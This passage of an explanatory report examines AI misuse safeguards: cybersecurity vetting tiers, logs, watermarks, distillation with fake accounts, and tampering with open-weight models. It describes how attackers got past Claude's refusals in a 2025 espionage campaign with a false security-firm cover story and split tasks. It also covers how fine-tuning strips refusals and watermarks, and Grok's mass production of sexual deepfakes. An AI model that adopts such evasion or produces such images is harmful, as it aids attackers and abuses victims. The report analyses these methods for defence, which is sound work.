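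This arrangement lets the provider match access to a person's job. Anthropic planned to give approved biologists a version that lifted the biology restrictions but kept the cybersecurity ones. A vetted vaccine researcher who turned out to be dishonest would therefore get no extra help with hacking.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to add others in the US and abroad. Since 9 November, organisations have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

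Restricting only the strongest model would leave a lot of dangerous ability on sale to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports results on CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalogue of known software weaknesses. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, but Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. The filters on Opus are therefore nearly as important as the restrictions on Mythos, and Anthropic's vetting now covers both models.

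### What an applicant has to prove

Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access for cybersecurity with three in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
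| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence that Anthropic can check with a third party, such as an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a weakness. A LinkedIn profile, which is easy to fake, usually isn't enough.

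A small testing firm without such credentials has to show that it registered at least a year ago and employs at least two certified testers. It also needs public information about its services and a recent contract, test report or client reference. These requirements would keep out most gangs posing as security companies, but also a skilled tester who started a business six months ago. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access at all, whatever they have discovered. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a foreign power company may in effect need approval from both.

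Vetting establishes who applied, but someone else could use the access later, so Anthropic also sets security rules for members. Organisations have to replace API keys, the passwords that their software uses to reach Claude, at least every seven days, so that a stolen key soon stops working. In the two higher tiers, they must also run background checks on staff. Extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities remain forbidden in every tier.

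Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes another drawback. AI companies now help decide which competing security firms get the best tools. A rejected firm can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic says Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand, so a tester whose contract is about to start may not get access in time. Volunteers who maintain open-source software may also be unable to pay for heavy use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help them.

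### OpenAI starts from the other end

OpenAI began with broader access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, in which users who pass stricter checks get access to stronger abilities. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced its list of invited users, OpenAI offered users in the highest tier GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. OpenAI wanted as many defenders as possible to have such tools.

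The two companies' policies have since become more alike. In August OpenAI divided its wider security project, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. It introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first giving access to only a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Anthropic had by then moved from access by invitation to open applications.

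Broader access helps more defenders but makes it more likely that an attacker will get through vetting. Suppose one in 1,000 approved applicants is an attacker. The chance of having admitted at least one attacker is about 5% with 50 users and over 99% with 5,000. A provider that wants thousands of vetted users therefore has to monitor how they use the model.

### What a log can show

A log is the provider's record of who sent which request, when, and what the model answered. If a fraudulent letter matches an answer in Anthropic's log, an investigator can trace it to an account, and from there to an email address, a payment card and the connections used to reach the account. Any of these may be stolen or disguised, but they give the investigator somewhere to start. Claude's text watermark can't link the letter to an account, because it carries no information about the user.

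Such tracing works only while the log exists. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their requests and answers for 30 days. It says it needs the data to recognise attacks spread over many requests, to study new jailbreaks and to find out where its filters block honest work. It deletes almost all the data after 30 days, records every time staff look at it, and doesn't use it to train models. Thirty days is long enough to investigate a burst of hacking but too short for many frauds, since a victim of a romance scam may not go to the police for months.

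Many companies don't want a supplier to store their confidential work even for 30 days. Anthropic plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the logs on cloud storage that the customer controls. Software still checks the logs for misuse, but by default the customer's staff review anything suspicious. This should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen password, but it would work badly if the customer were a front company. Its effectiveness therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts.

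Providers could give each account its own watermark key, so that the watermark identifies the account an output came from. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) tested this with nine text and three image schemes and up to 16 accounts. Someone holding all the keys could attribute at least 96% of outputs to the right account, though false matches would be a much bigger problem with millions of accounts.

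Aremu and colleagues' main worry is surveillance. Unlike a provider's log, a watermark travels with the text, so if the police received the keys for one investigation and kept them, they could go on recognising any watermarked text the same people published elsewhere, without asking the provider again. Outsiders may be able to link texts to accounts without the keys. After training on 4,000 known texts from each of 16 accounts, a classifier named the right account for 73% of new texts marked with a green list, compared with about 6% for guessing. When all accounts shared one key, it did little better than chance. Few people have published 4,000 AI-written texts under their own names, so this danger is greatest for prolific accounts, but it is still a good reason for providers to use one key for everyone and rely on logs for tracing.

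### What monitoring has caught

Providers publish some of the misuse they find. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude helped to break in, choose the data and write the ransom notes. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the data had already been stolen. In the same report, Anthropic said it had banned a seller of AI-written ransomware who charged $400 to $1,200 a copy.

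OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scam operations and covert propaganda campaigns. It judged that most of them used AI to speed up old methods. Monitoring can also reveal misuse that happens outside the service being monitored. In a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The user later asked for help editing a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

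These reports can't show how much misuse goes unnoticed. Providers choose which cases to publish, and a skilled attacker who leaves no unusual pattern won't appear in any of them. A ban stops only one account. A casual misuser loses a working tool, but a professional can pay for a new account. An honest company banned by mistake may lose software that its staff use all day.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

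Anthropic disclosed its best-known case of misuse on 13 November 2025. It said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The operators chose the targets and built a system that ran several copies of Claude alongside ordinary hacking tools, most of them free. They told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company and were carrying out authorised tests. They divided the attack into small tasks so that no single request revealed the whole purpose. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

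Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking into it. At its peak the system sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. But the operators were slowed down by having to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a secret discovery.

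Anthropic's staff noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, after the attackers had already broken into a small number of targets. The staff spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended, closing accounts as they identified them and warning the affected organisations. Anthropic didn't say when the operation began, so it is unclear how long it went unnoticed. The public learned of it two months after the discovery.

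The attackers got around Claude's unavailability in China and used a false job description to overcome its training to refuse. Monitoring caught them through the pattern across many requests, which is a reason to keep logs. Today's vetting would make the cover story harder to use, because Anthropic only lets companies with a verifiable record use its strongest models to write exploits. But a state can set up such a company years in advance, or hack a real one and use its account.

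Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Some security researchers complained that the company published no technical traces, such as the addresses the attackers used, for other organisations to look for in their own networks. The attribution to China and the 80% to 90% estimate are therefore hard for outsiders to check.

### Keeping the weights from being copied

A state might also try to steal the weights, which would put its copy of the model beyond all these controls.

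In 2024 the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the computers that run the model. It also defined five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and RAND thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Model weights are large files, so a provider can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the protected system. At one megabyte per second, copying a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, or two terabytes, would take about 23 days, which gives security staff plenty of time to notice. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits of this kind, along with a rule that more than one person must approve access to the weights. The security standard that includes these measures was designed to protect against criminals and most other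 hackers, but not against state programmes that specifically target the company.

Keeping a model's weights secure barely reduces ordinary customers' privacy or access. The burden falls mostly on employees, who face background checks, locked-down computers and slower research.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In *distillation*, the competitor sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only user accounts, so distillation is a good test of how well limits on users work against rich organisations.

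In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day if spread over a month, which is fewer than a busy programmer might send. Anthropic said that resellers ran networks of these accounts, mixed requests meant to copy Claude with those of ordinary customers, and replaced accounts as it closed them. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

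Identity checks and usage limits clearly made this operation harder, since it took 24,000 accounts, but 16 million exchanges still got through. Anthropic has since made the answers less useful for copying. Fable passes requests to a weaker model when they look like distillation. Since the release of Fable 5.1 in September 2026, newly created API accounts also can't edit Claude's earlier messages while preserving the record of its thinking, which copiers had done to extract that thinking. Existing accounts keep this feature until a later model arrives, to give honest developers time to adjust, but copiers can also keep using it on accounts they opened beforehand.

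The US government took up the allegations on 8 September 2026, when three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that, in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. AI companies everywhere do distil models, often their own, and the practice isn't in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, and fake accounts break their rules whatever the purpose.

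Sources also disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Much of the public evidence comes from American companies that compete with the accused companies. Even a partial copy matters for misuse, because its owner decides which safeguards it has, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all publish models that anyone can download.

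## Models that anyone can download and change

Once someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, its provider can no longer screen or log requests or close the user's account. The user also controls the software around the model. Stable Diffusion came with a step that added a watermark to each finished picture, but Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Stable Signature* that disabling one line of code stops this step.

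Users can leave out other safeguards that sit around a model in the same way, including classifiers and text watermarks such as SynthID-Text.

A safeguard inside the weights comes with every copy. To remove it, someone has to change the weights, usually by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing than building a model. Developers have tried to put watermarks into the weights, to make refusals survive fine-tuning, and to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

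### Marks built into the weights

Puccetti suggests "structural marking" for open-weight models, which means changing the model itself so that its output carries a mark no matter who runs it.

Stable Signature does this for pictures. Many image generators end with a decoder, a network that turns the model's internal numbers into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues first train an encoder and an extractor together, much as Google does for SynthID-Image, and then discard the encoder. They then fine-tune the generator's decoder until the extractor reads the same 48-bit signature in every picture the decoder produces. The fine-tuning takes about a minute on one graphics processor and uses fewer than 500 pictures.

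The detector counts how many of the 48 bits match. In an unmarked picture each bit should match half the time, so 41 or more match in only about 3 pictures in 10 million. With a stricter threshold, calculated to give one false positive in a billion, the detector found 99% of unedited pictures and 84% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area. A company could also identify which customer made a picture by giving each one a differently marked copy of the model, but this doesn't work for a public download because everyone gets the same copy. With 100,000 customers, the company could identify the right one for 98% of unedited pictures, but for only 40% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression.

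Hu, Jiang and colleagues showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) that further training can remove the watermark while keeping the quality of the pictures. Only one person has to do this, because others can then download the unmarked version. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) describes a newer method that trains the watermark into the network that removes the noise. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, that network is about ten times as large as the decoder, so retraining it takes more computing power.

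GaussMark marks text. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add a small random number to each weight in one layer of a language model, and these numbers are the key. To test a text, the detector calculates how those weights would have to change to make the text more likely. It then checks whether the changes point in the same direction as the key:

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the key, σ is the typical size of its numbers, g is the list of changes, and ‖g‖ is their overall size. The angle brackets mean multiplying each number in the key by the matching change and adding up the results. If a text has no connection with the key, ψ follows a standard bell curve, whoever wrote it, and exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time. As with other schemes, that 1% is an average over all possible keys.

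The publisher has to keep the original weights private, because anyone who had them could find the key by subtracting them from the marked weights. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) say in *OpenStamp* that their method therefore can't be used on a model whose original weights are already public. OpenStamp changes only the last layer, which gives each token its score. The altered layer favours one of several green lists, depending on the meaning of the preceding text.

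Bakshi and colleagues compared four watermarks in the open model Llama-2-7B. One was a "distilled" green list, made by training a model to imitate the output of another model with a green-list watermark. Another, called Unremovable, gives certain tokens the same advantage in every context. The researchers then changed the marked models as ordinary users often do, by compressing the weights to save memory (quantization) or fine-tuning the model to follow instructions. The table shows how many answers to instructions and 200-token news texts the detectors identified as watermarked, at a false positive rate of 1%.

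| Mark | News, unchanged model | News, compressed to 4 bits | News, after fine-tuning | Answers, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Unremovable | 99% | 99% | 97% | 71% |
| GaussMark | 85% | 85% | 78% | 30% |
| Distilled green list | 99% | 98% | 95% | 9% |

The last column is the most relevant to chatbots, since people mostly use them by giving instructions. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues found a similar loss with a newer Llama model. After they fine-tuned the model for a subject such as German or mathematics, detection of a distilled green-list watermark fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% in that subject, and to between 28% and 40% outside it.

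Users often merge two models by mixing their weights to combine their skills, which also weakens marks. They have shared more than 40,000 merged models on the website Hugging Face. To prepare a model for merging, Scharff and colleagues temporarily mix it with its unmarked original at every training step and adjust it so that the mixture carries the mark. This raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points with one common way of merging. For another mark, *MarkTune* (2025) reports that detection fell from 96% to 58% after merging and to 75% after compression to 8 bits, so the good results for compression in the table don't hold for every scheme.

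A watermark built into a model's weights can identify the output of someone who downloads the model and runs it unchanged. But it may be missing from a version that another person has adapted, even if nobody meant to remove it.

### Refusals that survive retraining

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a dangerous question but usually doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer it. Fine-tuning can therefore bring the answers back quickly. Some developers try to prevent this in advance by repeatedly retraining the model as an attacker would, then adjusting its weights so that the refusals survive.

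In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether tampering could weaken refusals in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with extra defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective settings for each. They counted an attempt only if the model's score on a general test fell by no more than 10%, because tampering can produce a model that answers everything but is too damaged to be much help. They succeeded with all 21 models. Preliminary tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

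They also applied seven published defences to three models. Most made little difference against a full-strength attack. One showed some benefit, but a model that its developers had released with this defence scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% without it. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

These results differ sharply from what developers have claimed. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while independent testers find that the best last for several hundred. A step is one update of the model's weights, based on a small batch of examples.

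The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. On one model, a carefully tuned defence cut the harmfulness of the answers after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a defence could help a company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model and screens their data. It might also help honest users, who can accidentally weaken a model's refusals when they train it on harmless material. An attacker who has the weights, however, can train for longer.

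### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training starts, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology related to weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and designed a filter with two stages:

1. Software searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stay in.
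2. A classifier reads the others and decides which ones to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was about 8% of the main collection and 9% of a smaller one used at the end of training. The full two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, where they had to judge each answer separately, and showed no loss on unrelated subjects.

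The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge at all.

That is a large improvement, but running 10,000 steps costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable text could now reverse the safeguard for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect that obtaining the text would be harder. They note that the test and the fine-tuning documents they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and they think truly dangerous material would be harder still to assemble.

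An attacker can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given summaries of scientific papers that contained the answers. Circuit breaking, a further kind of training that scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Someone who already has the right paper gains less from a model, although a novice may still benefit from help understanding it.

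Data filtering also works better against some misuses than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive language. Writing a fraudulent bank letter requires no rare facts, so removing a few subjects from the training data wouldn't stop a model from doing it.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in *protein language models*, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use them to predict the effect of a mutation, for example. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences reversed the decline for about $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. The sequences came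 from a public database, so finding the data is a much smaller obstacle here.

Other researchers are trying to make filtering harder to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens, so that a useful document isn't lost because of one passage. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also uses some of the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting such text. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring a filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

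| Method, in a model with 1 billion weights | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and training in reverse | 2.09 million |

The last method multiplied the attacker's work by 20, compared with 3 in the smallest model tested. If the advantage keeps growing with size, it could become substantial in the much larger models that companies publish. At 1 billion weights, the advantage is still small in absolute terms, because 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 to 20 novels.

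### How far open models trail closed ones

A safeguard that exists only on closed models loses much of its value once an open-weight model can do the same things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, put the average gap at four months in the first part of 2026, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months.

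The gap appears to be wider in cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that in August UK AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

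Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability in January and its filters and vetting stop every attacker. If open models trail closed ones by six months, attackers can download a model with the same ability in July, so the safeguards have given defenders half a year to prepare. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 to gain this kind of head start, which would have lasted until October or November with a gap of six to seven months. These gap estimates are averages over many tests, so an open model may match a particular skill earlier or later than they suggest.

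GLM-5.3 is already capable enough to help attackers. When developers fix a weakness in the Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the weakness. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic blocks people from writing exploits with Fable 5, but this does not affect someone using GLM-5.3. Sending out updates sooner would shorten the time in which these exploits work.

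For many misuses, the gap between downloadable and closed models hardly matters. A scammer who needs a convincing voice, or a pupil who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate, doesn't need the best current model. Once a downloadable model is good enough for the purpose, safeguards on later closed models can't stop people from using it.

### Tools for sexual fakes

Sexual deepfakes are probably the clearest example of misuse that requires only older open models. The person who orders the picture often makes no technical choices, because the maker of the "nudify" app has already chosen the model. An app maker who runs an open model can remove its filter once for all customers, and has no account that an AI provider could close.

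*Beyond Watermarks*, a 2024 essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that watermarks do little about nudify apps, which alter real photographs instead of generating new ones. According to the essay, there is relatively little evidence that watermarks work well on such edits.

People who make sexual images of children have an even stronger reason to avoid hosted services, which can log the request and link it to an account. This explains why an offender would prefer an open model, but it doesn't show what share of offenders use one. The images may not show this either, because a model without a watermark leaves no signal that identifies it.

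The Council on Foreign Relations essay focuses more on the platforms that help people create these images. It argues that the law should hold them accountable for AI-generated images of child abuse, because they can choose their training data carefully and filter what their models produce. Such a law could be enforced against a company that runs a nudify app or an image website, but it would be much harder to enforce against someone who already has a model that can make these images on their own computer.

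### The case for open weights

Open weights also have large benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. A public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with its data and training code. Mozilla makes Firefox and campaigns for open software, so it isn't neutral, but these are real uses that a large AI company would have little reason to support.

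Research on safeguards depends on open weights too. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could compare them, and Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models only because anyone can download and change them. Outsiders can't run the same tests on Claude or ChatGPT without the provider's help.

Open models also help defenders. A security tester whom Anthropic turns down for vetted access can use an open model instead, and a hospital can check its own software without sending confidential code to another company. Users also don't depend on the provider to keep an open model available. When the US government's order took Fable 5 offline for 19 days in June 2026, its customers had to wait or switch to another model. Nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded, even if it is dangerous.

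Ordinary businesses care about cost and independence. Mozilla reports that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. A company that can run its own model is less affected if one of a few large providers raises prices or changes its rules. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

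Many of these benefits don't require the most dangerous abilities. A model can help a farmer with a sick cassava plant even if it contains little information about human viruses. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that concentrates knowledge of a dangerous subject in a small part of the model's weights. A developer could then publish the model without that part and offer the complete version to trusted users. The technique is more promising for biology than for hacking, because finding weaknesses in software relies heavily on the same programming skills that make a model useful to honest programmers.

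## Whether safeguards matter against determined attackers

Anyone who can run a downloaded model can avoid the filters, watermarks and account checks of hosted services. Critics see this as a reason to doubt safeguards altogether, because the people they still restrict may never have been very dangerous.

### The sceptical argument

At full strength, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

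1. Determined attackers can get unmarked or unfiltered output.
2. Determined attackers cause most of the harm.
3. Safeguards burden everyone else.
4. Therefore, safeguards are not worth having.

The EFF supports the claim about unmarked output by pointing out that a government that wants to spread disinformation can build its own model and is "unlikely to be so polite as to watermark its output". Attackers with less money can have a good model write a text, then have a weaker, unmarked model reword it. Both routes have become easier since the EFF wrote, because a government can now download a model only months behind the best.

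The Council on Foreign Relations essay lists three gaps in watermarking: developers who adapt a model can remove its mark, attackers can forge marks, and some open models will never add any. The essay also warns that if people come to trust watermarks, propagandists will gain more from unmarked fakes, which will seem real, and from forged marks on photographs of real events, which will make the events seem invented. It argues that requiring every model to add watermarks could restrict how developers adapt open models.

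In *Watermarking in Images Will Not Solve AI-Generated Content Abuse*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Lisinska argues that even a perfectly reliable watermark would not solve the problem. A fake nude picture causes distress even when it is clearly labeled. People tend to believe misinformation that fits their views, whatever the label says. Viewers who rely on watermarks may also fail to notice that a real photograph has been manipulated.

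None of these critics draws the full conclusion. The Council on Foreign Relations essay calls watermarking worth pursuing because it makes manipulation harder for the average user and probably reduces its volume. All three also write mainly about watermarks, which burden honest users very little. A reader may get "grey" instead of "overcast" from a chatbot. The complaint about burdens applies much better to filters and vetting, which can do far more harm to a vaccine researcher's work by sending questions to a weaker model.

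### Friction, delay and exposure

Even if all three premises are true, safeguards may still be worth having. Less determined people cause the rest of the harm, and most of them may give up when a safeguard blocks them. A safeguard can also delay or expose an attacker it doesn't stop.

Suppose a model has 900 casual misusers, who do 1 unit of harm each, and 100 determined ones, who do 20 units each. A safeguard stops 80% of the casual misusers and 10% of the determined ones.

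| | Casual | Determined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Misusers stopped | 720 | 10 | 730 (73%) |
| Harm without the safeguard | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
| Harm prevented | 720 | 200 | 920 (32%) |

Determined attackers do 69% of the harm in this example, as the sceptic says, and the safeguard misses nine in ten of them, but it still prevents almost a third of the total harm. It is worth having if this benefit, 920 units, exceeds what honest users lose in convenience, privacy and useful work. The sceptic mentions that loss but never compares it with the benefit.

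If harm were more concentrated, with each determined attacker doing 1,000 units of it, the same safeguard would still stop 73% of misusers but prevent only about 11% of the harm. The number of accounts closed or requests blocked is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a provider prevents.

The table leaves out delay and exposure, which both reduce the harm done by attackers it counts as not stopped. An attacker who needs three months to find a substitute tool loses that time, and defenders can use it to prepare. Attackers who get past a safeguard can also still be caught, as Anthropic caught the hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign after they had got past Claude's refusals.

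### When misusers switch tools

*Displacement* has the opposite effect. If half of the 720 blocked casual misusers and nine of the ten blocked determined attackers find another tool that works just as well, the safeguard prevents only 360 + 20 = 380 units of harm, or 13% of the total.

The substitute may be worse, though. If it works for only a quarter of the casual misusers who switch, the harm prevented rises to 650 units, or 22%. For each group, the harm prevented is

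N × h × s × (1 − d × r)

where N is the number of misusers, h is the harm each would do, s is the share the safeguard stops, d is the share of those who switch, and r is the share of their original harm that they still manage to do. Displacement cancels the benefit completely only if everyone switches and loses nothing by it.

For fake sexual pictures, substitutes are easy to find. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could access 135 nudify apps in the Apple and Google stores, although both companies prohibit such apps. Parental controls made no difference, and apps kept working on the test phones after the companies removed them from their stores.

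People who have to ask strangers for help succeed much less often. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found 16,876 requests for such pictures on the anonymous forum 4chan, three quarters of them for pictures of non-celebrities. Only 22.6% of the requests received a matching response. Some others may have been fulfilled privately, but the figure suggests that r can be well below 1 for people without a tool of their own.

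In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for displacement and deterrence after two events in 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider.

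The researchers followed three other websites for 48 weeks. They combined data from the sites' other pornographic sections to forecast how active each section where people shared or requested deepfakes would have been without the two events. Activity then rose above most of these forecasts. 4chan's request board received about 3,300 more posts a week than forecast, the deepfake section of a second site about 740 more, and the AI section of a third about 100 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes or similar fakes.

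Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved to other sites and that the law did not deter people. The evidence against a large deterrent effect is fairly good, since none of the three sites showed a sustained fall. The evidence for displacement is weaker, because activity on the second site began to rise in March, before either event. AI image tools were also improving, which could have raised activity in the AI sections but not in the ordinary pornographic sections used for the forecasts. The researchers did not track individual users from MrDeepfakes, so some of the growth may have come from new users.

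The study tested a law and the loss of a website, not a safeguard in an AI model. A new law deters people only if they expect someone to enforce it, and the study found no sign that the three sites were removing pictures, so their users may have seen little risk.

Safeguards that drive misusers elsewhere can also make them harder to catch. A person who switches from a hosted service to a downloaded model no longer leaves requests in a provider's log. A provider that suspects serious crime may therefore learn more by watching an account for a few days than by blocking it at once, but the user can do harm in the meantime.

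### Sexual deepfakes and the Grok episode

A sexual deepfake can harm the person in it even when viewers know it is fake. In January 2026, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted an enormous number of fake sexual pictures of real people from its own public account on the social network X. Viewers could see from the account's name that an AI had made the pictures, so a watermark or label would have added almost nothing.

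X users had recently become able to ask Grok to edit photographs in public posts. Interest surged on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, estimated that Grok made just over three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 cases in a sample of 20,000 images.

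Nudify apps and open image models had existed for years, but they took more effort to use than Grok. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that an abuser used to need: find a tool, upload a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private, and post it somewhere else. With Grok, a single public reply replaced all four steps. According to an analysis cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the Grok account produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on 5 and 6 January. TechSpot gives an average of 79 an hour for the other leading websites combined.

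That contrast is strong evidence that friction matters. If other tools made safeguards pointless, a free and easy tool should have added little to the total. The two figures exaggerate the effect somewhat, because many of Grok's pictures showed people in bikinis rather than naked, and Musk's posts drew attention to the feature. But those reasons seem unlikely to explain a more than eightyfold difference.

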